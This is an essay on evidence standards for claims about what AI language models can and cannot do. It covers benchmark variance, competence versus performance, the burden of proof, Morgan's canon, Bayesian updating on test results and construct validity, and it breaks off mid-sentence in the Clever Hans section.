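# Standards of evidence for claims about what AI models understand and what they cannot do

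## What counts as a strong claim about AI cognition

A strong claim about AI cognition is a claim that an AI model has, or lacks, some general mental ability. "It reasons" and "it only imitates reasoning" are both strong claims. A report that a model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly is weaker, because it describes only how the model did on those questions. People act on strong claims of both kinds. Someone who offers a chatbot as a therapist assumes that it understands patients to some useful degree, and a developer may release a model on the assumption that it could not help anyone build a weapon. The standard of evidence is how strong the evidence must be before a claim deserves acceptance, and nobody can set it until the claim is clear. Claims are often unclear because "can" and "understand" each have several meanings, and the two sides of a dispute may be using different ones.

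### How people test a language model

Most of these claims concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Given a user's text, called the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This step, called sampling, usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

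The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. The tester must first decide how to run it. She can ask each question alone or put a few worked examples before it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model picks up the pattern from such examples without any change to its parameters, and keeps nothing from them for the next call. She can also demand the answer at once or let the model write out its reasoning first. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) points out that this choice alone can turn failure into success on the same problem. She also chooses the harness, the software that sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. In automated testing, a program scores the answers, and that program is often another language model, according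 to NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge. A score therefore depends on the prompt, the harness and the scoring rule as well as the model.

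The same average score can also reflect quite different behaviour. A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on any given table problem than on any given logic problem, and most of the variation on the table problems was between questions. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer would want to know how consistent the models are on that kind of question, which can't be inferred from the average.

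### A score, a general ability, or understanding

"The model scored 83%" describes accuracy only on the questions it was asked. Extending the claim even to similar questions makes it less certain. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the larger population of similar questions from which that set might have been drawn. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, we can conclude only that one model did better on the questions in the benchmark.

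A claim of general ability steps much further. Someone who writes that a model "can reason about cause and effect" means more than the few hundred items on which she tested it. *The Master Key Hypothesis*, a technical paper on moving abilities from one model to another, offers a formal version. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) takes a range of questions Q and a range of prompts P, and averages the model's score m over both:

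E[ m(model; q, p) ], with q drawn from Q and p from P.

The model has the capability if this average is significantly above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording. This definition can be checked, but averaging over prompts can hide strong performance on one of them. If a model gets 95% of the questions right with one prompt and 5% with each of nine others, its average is 14%. With τ at 50%, the model lacks the capability by this definition but has it if judged by what it does when well prompted, so two researchers could agree on every number and still report opposite conclusions. The paper partly accounts for this by calling a capability "latent" when prompting can bring it out and "absent" only when the model would need training to acquire it.

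Claims about understanding also depend on what the word means, which is disputed. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the dispute with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding consists in good performance, but EQUATION does if understanding consists in having the right internal workings, in which case the test score is only indirect evidence.

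A better test would resolve part of this disagreement. LOOK-UP returns nothing for a time that isn't in its table, so a person who cares only about performance can also prefer EQUATION, provided that she counts performance on new cases. The remaining disagreement is about evidence. Chen and colleagues call accounts of the first sort ability-based and those of the second sort model-based. They note that some people also require conscious experience or a certain history, such as a concept of a strawberry that came, by some route, from strawberries. No benchmark score could satisfy someone who requires experience. There is also no consensus to rely on, since van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

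### Absent, partly present, robustly present

Ability claims also differ in degree, which a yes-or-no question hides. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) distinguish between claiming that a capability is completely absent from a model, partially present, or robustly present. They complain that researchers usually settle this informally, with one group publishing successes, another finding a surprising failure, and each treating its own sample as typical. Their example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, on which papers reached different conclusions depending on the questions they used. Such results are compatible, because a model with a partially present capability would succeed on some questions and fail on others.

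To make the claims precise, Anwar and colleagues suggest writing f|A ≈ g, which means "model f has capability g over domain A". For example, if g is addition and A is the whole numbers of up to three digits, a model could add robustly over A but be unable to add fifty-digit numbers at all. Anyone who uses the notation has to specify A, whereas most published claims about reasoning leave the domain unstated.

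Ability is a matter of degree even on a single question. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, sorts tasks by the model's probability of solving them. Below a tiny threshold ε, a task is effectively out of reach. Above a higher threshold δ, the model solves it reliably, and lucky guesses fall in between. If a model solves a problem three times in ten, a tester who runs it once will most likely record a failure, while one who runs it ten times will almost certainly see at least one success. Neither result alone measures the model's ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats a failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since a single failure can come from ambiguous wording or from a scoring program that misread the answer.

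### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished performance from competence. Performance is how well a system does on a given test on a given occasion. Competence is the underlying ability that the performance should reveal. Millière and Rathkopf define it as the system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge" because it might seem to apply only to people.

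Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student can pass without knowing the subject by copying her neighbour's answers, or know the subject but panic and fail. Teachers guard against both errors. Millière and Rathkopf find that researchers studying language models guard almost entirely against the first. They doubt the successes but take the failures at face value, even though auxiliary factors, such as an awkward answer format, can make a competent system fail.

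The definition of competence is weakest where it refers to "ideal conditions", because a tester who improves the conditions may be removing an obstacle or doing part of the work. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add, and that can multiply once the prompt fully explains and demonstrates multiplication by repeated addition. They regard it as an open problem whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one. The practical remedy is to speak of a capability, meaning what a model can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, computation and further training. The claim that this model multiplies when the prompt contains the method is true in either case.

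### What one case can prove, and what no search can

One success proves that some prompt gets the right answer out of a model, if chance and copying are ruled out. The claim that no prompt will work covers every prompt anyone could write, so even a thousand failed prompts don't prove it.

The number of possible prompts is finite, since a model accepts only so much text, but it is far too large to test them all. The small teaching model that van Duijn and colleagues describe has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, which allows about 10^451 different prompts of just 100 tokens. When outputs are sampled, a prompt that failed once may also succeed on a second run.

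A popular maxim sums this up as "you can't prove a negative". Tom Standage, an editor at *The Economist*, applied it to technology in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe* (2011), which holds that proving a technology harmless is as impossible as proving that there are no black swans. The philosopher Steven Hales, in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), thinks the maxim is plainly false, and he has good arguments. Logic contains provable negatives, such as the law that no proposition is both true and not true. Any proof of a positive statement P also proves a negative, namely that P is not false. Deductive arguments can also have negative conclusions. For example, if unicorns had existed, there would be evidence in the fossil record. There is none, so unicorns never existed.

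The remaining negative claims rest on a search. People have searched for Bigfoot and found nothing, but a believer can still say that he is somewhere they haven't looked. Hales grants that such a search can't give certainty, but replies that neither can any other reasoning from past cases, whether its conclusion is positive or negative. The positive claim "All swans are white" rested on a great many white swans, and it was disproved when Europeans saw black ones in Australia.

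Hales is right about the maxim, but Standage's difficulty remains in another form. "There are no black swans" is hard to prove because it covers the whole world, and the word "no" adds little to the difficulty. "There is no black swan on this pond" is just as negative, and anyone can settle it by looking.

Negative claims about language models divide in the same way. Some are deductive. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the standard design cannot solve many step-by-step reasoning problems in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, but that writing out intermediate steps extends what they can do. Other claims cover a limited set of cases and need only a check, such as "the model got none of these fifty questions right with this prompt". The most common kind has the same form as the unicorn argument: if the model could do this, it would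 have done it on our test; it didn't; so it can't. This argument is valid, but the support for its first premise depends on how good the test is.

### Why "the model can add" is also a universal claim

One correct sum shows only that a model got that sum right, while the claim "the model can add" also covers sums that nobody has tried. There are 10^20 ordered pairs of whole numbers of up to ten digits, and checking them all at a million per second would take about three million years. A test of 1,000 sums covers one pair in 10^17, so the claim that the model can add the rest is an inference.

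The claim that a model can add usually means that, under some reasonable way of asking, the model gets at least a certain share of the sums in some range right. It rarely means that the model never gets a sum wrong, since people who can add make mistakes too. Denying the claim therefore means that the model falls short of that share under every reasonable way of asking. Both the claim and its denial go beyond the evidence. One good prompt can be enough for the positive claim, but it still requires generalising from the sums tried to those not tried. The negative claim requires this too, and also requires generalising from the prompts tried to every other prompt, harness and computation limit. Anwar and colleagues conclude that, in safety testing, prompting and further training can reveal a capability but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one.

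Whichever side has to supply the missing evidence, either can narrow its claim until a test could decide it. That means specifying a range of tasks, the conditions, a success rate and the version of the model, because developers replace models under the same brand name. The examples below use the GPT-5 release of 7 August 2025, which Chen and colleagues mention as an example of a particular system as opposed to "language models" in general. The thresholds are invented for illustration.

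| Claim as people make it | Task range | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5 can add" | Sums of two whole numbers of 1 to 20 digits, every length equally likely | 7 August 2025 release; one fixed prompt with three worked examples; written steps allowed; no calculator or code | At least 99% correct |
| "GPT-5 cannot add" | Sums of two 50-digit numbers | Same release; each of 20 listed prompts; answer given at once, without written steps; no tools, no further training | At most 5% correct with every one of the 20 prompts |
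| "GPT-5 understands addition" | Worked sums of 1 to 20 digits, each with one planted error in carrying | Same release; one fixed prompt; written steps allowed; no tools | Finds the error and gives the right total in at least 95% |

The first two rows could both be true, although the sentences they replace contradict each other. A random sample of sums can test either row, and statistics can determine how large the sample must be. The second row doesn't cover a twenty-first prompt or what the model does when it has room to write out its steps, and claims about those need a different kind of evidence. The third row will satisfy only people who think that understanding is a matter of what a system can do. Someone with a model-based account would accept a pass as indirect evidence at best, and would need a fourth row about what happens inside the model while it adds.

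## Deciding who has to prove what

Once a claim is narrow enough to test, the burden of proof determines who has to supply the evidence and what everyone else should believe in the meantime. In arguments about AI models, some people place the burden on anyone who says that a machine thinks. Others reply that we credit people with intelligence because of how they behave, so a machine that behaves the same way deserves the same credit until someone shows otherwise. Some people favor neither side at the start, and others first want to know how serious a mistake would be.

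### Whoever claims cognition must prove it

Psychologists have a strict version of this rule for animals. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed what psychologists now call Morgan's canon, which says that nobody should attribute an action to a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one could produce it. Morgan had a dog that opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the action, so the lower explanation is trial and error. The higher one is that the dog understood how latches work. For a language model that solves a logic puzzle, the lower explanation might be that it matched the puzzle to similar ones in its training text.

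Morgan's wording leaves open what to believe when a higher and a lower process would both explain the facts. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes two readings that researchers often confuse. On the conservative reading, they should conclude that the lower process is at work, while on the restraining reading, they should only avoid endorsing the higher one. Morgan wavered between the two. The difference matters for AI because only the conservative reading lets a sceptic go from "it might just be pattern matching" to "it is just pattern matching". Fitzpatrick calls this move "armchair denialism" because the sceptic only has to think of a lower explanation, not test it.

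Morgan defended his canon by appealing to evolution. Its defenders usually say instead that lower explanations are simpler, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace his argument to two assumptions: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. So if the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the behaviour gives no reason to think that a higher one evolved. Unlike most philosophers, Clatterbuck and Sober consider this a good argument, although defending the canon isn't their main aim.

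The argument for assuming the lower process doesn't carry over easily to language models. Training changes a model's parameters in whatever way improves its predictions, and a general method of adding might improve them more than memorizing many separate sums. We can't assume that the lower process, in this case memorization, came first or is more common.

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised another version of the rule, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is good advice for anyone who finds machine reasoning extraordinary, but people disagree about whether it is. Someone who expects a system trained on a vast amount of human argument to pick up some reasoning would find it extraordinary to claim that it picked up none.

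The mathematician Elchanan Mossel puts the burden on the claimant for a different reason in *The Refutability Gap* (2026; retitled *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* by June 2026). He starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a statement is scientific only if evidence could refute it. He uses it to challenge reports that language models have reached human-level general intelligence or made discoveries of their own.

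Suppose that a researcher announces that a model has found a new theorem. A critic who suspects copying would have to find the original in the training data, which the company keeps private. If she tries to repeat the experiment, the company may have updated the model since. Without the transcript, she can't tell how much of the idea the researcher supplied in his prompts. Nor does she know how many failed attempts he left out. Mossel concludes that such an announcement isn't a rigorous scientific claim, and he asks for four disclosures:

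- T, the training algorithm.
- D, the training data, with an effective tool for searching it.
- A, the model that results from the training.
- P, the full transcript of the prompts and answers.

If a system carries summaries from one chat to the next, he wants every chat that contributed. If the claim is that AI made a team faster, he also wants a list of the people, their effort and their main resources, because the result should be compared with what the same team would have done without AI.

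Mossel is persuasive about one-off discoveries, but less so about abilities that a model can show repeatedly. Anyone with access to a given release of GPT-5 can write new sums and check its answers, so "GPT-5 can add 20-digit numbers" is refutable even if the training data stay secret. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, regard newly written questions as the gold standard for ruling out contamination, which occurs when the training data contain test questions or close copies of them. They admit that it's unclear how different a new question has to be. Mossel's own remedy has a similar gap, since a discovery could be in the data in another language or formulation, and he grants that a search might miss it.

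Secrecy also hampers anyone who says that the model copied the theorem, because nobody can check that claim against the hidden data either. The secrecy means only that no one has shown that the model reasoned its way to the theorem.

### Behaviour that would be enough in a person

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks gave the opposite answer in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they say that it does. All four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields from philosophy to computer science.

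Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, reproduces the core of their argument. We judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence builds up, and the four see no reason to judge machines differently.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The lowest tier, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In that test, a judge chats by text and guesses whether the other party is human. In March 2025, another San Diego group found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent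 creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people make. Chen, Belkin and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They don't require perfection, a body or independent goals. In their view, an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent.

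Chen, Belkin and colleagues also object to some sceptics' "hypotheses that retreat before each new success", which always predict failure just beyond what models can already do. They think that no result will ever count against these sceptics' denial that a model reasons. Mossel makes nearly the same complaint about the claim that a model does reason, which he thinks no result could refute. Both complaints are fair against anyone who won't say in advance what would change their mind. But a sceptic who finds a flaw in a test and writes a better one isn't retreating, provided she accepts the new test's result.

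The comparison with people conflates two kinds of reasoning that Sober (2000) distinguishes in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*. In the first, I infer your state of mind from your behavior alone. In the second, I notice that I am usually in a certain state of mind when I behave in a certain way, and I infer that you are in the same state when you behave that way. The second works better the more you resemble me, and a language model resembles me much less than another person does.

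The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in the comments at Daily Nous that it is not biased to ask more of a machine than of a person who we know has no phone to cheat with. In principle, he says, a big enough look-up table could hold a good reply to anything a person might type, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He calls the step from behaviour to intelligence an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Such an inference should use everything we know, including how the thing we are judging came about. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but she would be right to look harder if she knew that many people had been making convincing imitations.

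This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but the look-up table shows only that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. No such table could fit in the visible universe, so it isn't a serious rival explanation of what an actual chatbot does. Maudlin answers that language models prove that a system can give good answers without intelligence and still be small enough to build, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

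Other commenters objected to the definition. Daniel Story pointed out that the four begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss the demand for tasks that need a body as anthropocentric. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example hardly answers this. More test results wouldn't settle either objection, because both concern what the claim means.

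In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) offer experimental support for caution when a model's behaviour matches people's. They studied Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. For one of the tasks, Da Pelo's team gave other language models only information about the task's structure. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, without being trained on those choices. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against the "ascription fallacy" of inferring human-like workings from human-like output. Their warning applies to claims that a model thinks as we do, but it has less force against Chen, Belkin and colleagues,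 who say that intelligence needn't follow the human pattern.

### Explaining the behaviour without a mind

*Nature* also printed a reply by Alfredo Vannacci (2026), *AI and the human mind*. He argues that the human mind is a black box, which we can judge only by its outputs, but that language models are not, because we built them and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. He thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour, so we don't need to invoke understanding as well. To establish general intelligence in a machine, he would want evidence that its known mechanism alone can't fully account for what it does.

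Vannacci's letter is a debunking argument. It accepts that the behaviour is impressive and denies that it is evidence of a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues had examined such arguments the year before. They think that attributing some mentality to a system that converses coherently is a reasonable default, which further evidence can defeat, and they set two conditions that a debunking explanation must meet to make the mental one superfluous:

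- Competition: accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the mental one.
- Better explanation: the debunking explanation is the better of the two, for example because it assumes less and is otherwise as good.

The argument that a model "only predicts the next token" has trouble meeting the first condition. A neuroscientist can describe a person's decision as the firing of nerve cells without denying that the person decided. Likewise, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and a small logic problem. A model might learn to predict such endings by learning some logic.

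The trouble with the second condition is that token prediction explains every output equally well, right or wrong, so we can't use it to predict which problems a model will solve. The hypothesis that a model can work out what people believe is more useful, because it implies that the model will correctly answer questions about new stories in which someone has a mistaken belief.

These conditions expose a weakness in Vannacci's standard. Every physical system has some mechanism that fully accounts for what it does, so even an intelligent machine would fail his test as soon as we knew how it worked. He could answer that people are exempt from the test because our concept of intelligence comes from them, but that doesn't explain why knowing a mechanism should count against the intelligence of anything else.

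Debunking does work in some cases. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains why a model can describe experiences, and that this explanation competes with the idea that the model has experiences. They also accept that "superficial pattern matching", unlike token prediction, is a real rival to ability as an explanation of a model's success, because it implies that the model will fail when the details of a problem change.

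Another kind of debunker argues that models lack the history that understanding requires. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that training data never include sharing thoughts with a listener, so the generated text can't be based on any model of the reader's mind. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system might learn to represent people's intentions in order to predict what they write, or when developers train it to give answers that people prefer. The debunker would have to show that the system didn't learn this, and that understanding requires such a history.

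The remaining strategy is to look for failures. If a model passes one test of an ability but fails a slightly altered version, the ability no longer looks like the best explanation for the pass. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that people have odd failures too. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

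Grzankowski and colleagues arrive at what they call modest inflationism. They would attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to a model on undemanding accounts of those states, such as the view that a belief is an internal state with the right content and effects. A reader who thinks belief requires more than that can accept nearly all of their argument and still reject their conclusion about belief. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

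### Neither side starts ahead

The philosopher Elliott Sober asks what could justify a default against higher faculties in the first place. His example in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* is a dog that may believe things about the world (a bone is in the yard) and may also believe things about minds (its owner sees it digging). He assumes that any animal with beliefs of the second sort also has beliefs of the first. Then, whatever the evidence E,

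Pr(beliefs about minds | E) ≤ Pr(beliefs about the world | E).

This is certain, but it can't be what Morgan meant. No evidence could ever reverse it, and Morgan thought that evidence could justify attributing a higher faculty. His canon has to compare two hypotheses that exclude each other, and say that before any evidence comes in,

Pr(beliefs about the world and about minds) < Pr(beliefs about the world only).

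Probability theory doesn't imply this, just as it doesn't imply that a basket is less likely to hold exactly two apples than exactly one. To judge which number of apples is more likely, we would want to know something about baskets. For minds, Sober finds neither the frequency data nor the well-confirmed theory we would need. Anyone who applies his point to AI will ask what evidence shows that models with general abilities are rarer than models that imitate those abilities.

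The term "null hypothesis" can hide this gap. In a statistical test, researchers assume there is no effect until the data count strongly against that assumption. Some then treat "the animal has no such ability" as a null hypothesis that should stand until somebody refutes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, experimental design and the mathematics of the test justify favouring the null hypothesis in statistics, but neither justification carries over to a choice between two theories of the mind. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss conclude that sceptics have to explain why their view should be the null hypothesis.

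Sober still lets simplicity count, but by a fixed amount that data can outweigh. He uses a rule from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a hypothesis will predict new data:

score = log(probability of the data if the hypothesis fits as well as it can) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities in the hypothesis. In Sober's imaginary experiment, a chimpanzee can send food to itself, to a neighbour, to both or to neither. It feeds both in 49% of trials, only itself in 46%, only the neighbour in 3% and neither in 2%. One hypothesis is that it cares only about itself. Another has two more adjustable quantities, which allow for some concern for the neighbour. If the percentages come from 1,000 trials, the selfish hypothesis scores higher. If they come from 2,000, the more complex one does.

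Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism, which says not to endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. He quotes Sober's remark that the only protection we need against Morgan's errors is "empiricism". A default can also discourage research. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees tell each other where food is, and a lower explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers, was available throughout. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have made the discovery if he had accepted the lower explanation.

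The best reason for keeping some asymmetry is that people see minds too readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving shapes, and almost everyone described the shapes as fighting or chasing one another. It is far easier to see a mind in a chatbot that writes fluent English. Researchers also have reason to be careful because of past errors, such as the belief that the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic. Fitzpatrick replies that scientists have also made the opposite mistake. For much of the twentieth century, many assumed without direct evidence that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. If both errors are common, researchers should guard against both.

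Neutrality also has a limit that Evidentialism doesn't remove. Evidence can only change an existing probability, so anyone who uses a test to estimate how likely an ability is has to start from some figure, even if they call it neutral.

### How much a passed test should change anyone's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how the starting point and the test work together. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability, which is her prior. A model with the ability would pass her test 95% of the time, but a model without it would pass 60% of the time by using a shortcut. A shortcut is a way of getting right answers that doesn't use the ability and fails when the questions change. The two pass rates are the likelihoods, the probabilities of passing under each hypothesis.

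The model passes. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have the ability and 190 of them would pass. The other 800 would lack it, and 480 of those would pass too. Only 190 of the 670 passes come from models with the ability:

P(ability | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 0.28.

A pass has taken her from 20% to 28%, which is not much. Now suppose that she had used a control, a version of the test built to rule out one alternative explanation, and that it cut the shortcut's pass rate to 10%. Then only 80 of the 800 models without the ability would pass:

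P(ability | pass) = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08) ≈ 0.70.

The model passes in both cases. The controlled pass counts for more because a model without the ability would probably have failed.

People with other priors would end up elsewhere:

| Prior probability of the ability | After passing the ordinary test | After passing the controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
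| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Each pass multiplies a person's starting odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is about 1.6 for the ordinary test and 9.5 for the controlled one. A second controlled test that is open to none of the same shortcuts would multiply the odds by 9.5 again, so two passes would take the person who started at 0.05 to 0.83. Sagan's maxim follows from the same arithmetic. To become 90% sure, someone who starts at 50% needs evidence with a ratio of 9, and someone who starts at 1% needs a ratio of 891.

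### The cost of being wrong

Two people can agree on how probable a claim is and still disagree about whether that is probable enough to accept it. The philosophers Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas argue that the answer depends partly on practical and moral values. This is called the argument from inductive risk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, evidence never strictly implies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts or rejects one risks a mistake. A strict standard produces more false negatives and a lax one more false positives, so choosing between them requires deciding which mistake is worse.

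The standard can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × A, because accepting does harm only if the claim is false. The expected cost of rejecting is p × R. Accepting is better when

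(1 − p) × A < p × R, which is the same as p > A / (A + R).

Suppose the ability in the example is finding security flaws in software, and a hospital is considering whether to let the model replace its human reviewers. Wrongly accepting that the model has the ability will cost the hospital $9 million in missed flaws, while wrongly rejecting the claim will cost it $1 million in reviewers it didn't need. The hospital's threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, so even the controlled pass, at 0.70, isn't enough.

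A government office must decide whether to require safeguards in case criminals use the same model to find flaws. Wrongly accepting the claim would waste $1 million on safeguards, and wrongly rejecting it would lead to $9 million in losses from break-ins. The office's threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, which the ordinary pass, at 0.28, exceeds. Given the same evidence, the office should act as if the model has the ability and the hospital should act as if it doesn't, without contradiction. A developer that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is reasoning like the office.

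One reply is that researchers should report the probability and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs. That is good practice where possible, but the probability depends on earlier choices, such as when to stop testing and how to score an ambiguous answer, and mistakes in those choices can also do harm. A more serious worry is that people will let the costs affect their estimate of the probability. The hospital's fear of missed flaws is a reason to demand more evidence, but it doesn't make the model less able.

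People may also disagree about the threshold. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal welfare, proposed that policy should treat a whole order of animals as sentient once at least one of its species shows one credible indicator of sentience. Michael Woodruff thought this required too little evidence, while Rachael Brown thought it required too much when several weak signs pointed the same way.

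### What a better test can settle

Better tests help most with disagreements about likelihoods. Mossel's complaint is one example, because outsiders who can't see the training data can't tell whether a model without the ability would pass 60% of the time or 10%. Maudlin's comparison with people is another, because a machine may have ways of passing that an unaided person lacks. A well-designed control can partly address both objections, but not Vannacci's. If token prediction would produce the same behaviour with or without understanding, the two likelihoods are equal, and passing a test shouldn't change anyone's mind.

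The conservative reading of Morgan's canon and Sober's objection to it are both about priors. Disagreements about priors shrink as good evidence comes in, as long as both sides agree on how to interpret it. The hospital and the government office differ only about how bad each kind of error would be, so no test of the model could make them agree.

Keeping these apart also helps to distinguish failing to show that a model has an ability from showing that it lacks it. Suppose we want to be 90% sure before asserting either that an ability is present or that it is absent. After the model passes the ordinary test, the tester puts the probability that it has the ability at 28%. That leaves a 72% probability that it lacks the ability, so she can't assert either. If the model had failed the controlled test instead, the probability of the ability would have dropped to 0.01 / 0.73, or about 1%, and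 she could have asserted its absence.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that a model with the ability would pass 95% of the time. If an awkward answer format made such a model fail half the time, the same failure would leave a 12% chance that the tested model had the ability, and she could no longer say it was absent. Someone who says "it can't" must therefore also show that a model with the ability would have passed.

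## Building a test, and why finding its flaws is easier

A passed test supports a claim of ability only if a model without the ability would probably have failed it. The test's designer must therefore block every plausible way of passing without the ability, including ways nobody has thought of, and show that the test measures the ability it is named after. Finding a flaw is easier because a critic needs only one explanation that the designer missed.

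A test designer's task gets harder as the number of possible explanations for a passing score grows. Suppose there are ten ways to pass a reasoning test without reasoning, and she has a 95% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. Her chance of blocking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty ways, it is about 36%, so even a careful designer will often publish a flawed test.

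### Construct validity

Psychologists call a general ability such as analogical reasoning a "construct". A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is named after. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines, explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a benchmark for analogical reasoning is valid to the extent that its scores predict the more general ability. She thinks most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because they predict real-world performance poorly.

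At the Loebner competition, a contest based on the Turing test, one winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Judges also mistook a person for a machine because the person wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, use these cases to argue that success in such a game can't define understanding. Success is only inductive evidence, and people who want to rely on it must first agree on which behaviour they care about and under which conditions. The paper includes a checklist of 16 questions to help test designers do this.

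A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, points out that people need intelligence to play chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, yet programs without general intelligence have mastered them. He raises the same concern about FrontierMath, a set of new mathematics problems that experts wrote and kept private to prevent contamination. A person may need deep insight to solve these problems, but Fodor thinks it is an open question whether a model does, especially since the scoring checks only a numerical answer and not the reasoning.

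He has some evidence of such a difference on GPQA, the set of science questions. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions but only twice as well on the easier ones, while models scored about the same on both. This suggests that models answer these questions differently from people, but it doesn't show that they use a superficial trick, because a different method can still be competent.

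### Clever Hans and the bouncing climber

Psychologists who study animals and babies have dealt with these problems for more than a century. In 1904 people hailed a German horse called Clever Hans as the first thinking animal. He did arithmetic, read clocks and identified composers, answering by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected that his trainer was giving him the answers, but Hans still performed when the trainer was away. An official study that year concluded his abilities were genuine.

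The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied two conditions. He had people ask questions to which they didn't know the answer, and he prevented Hans from seeing the questioner's face. Hans failed in both cases:

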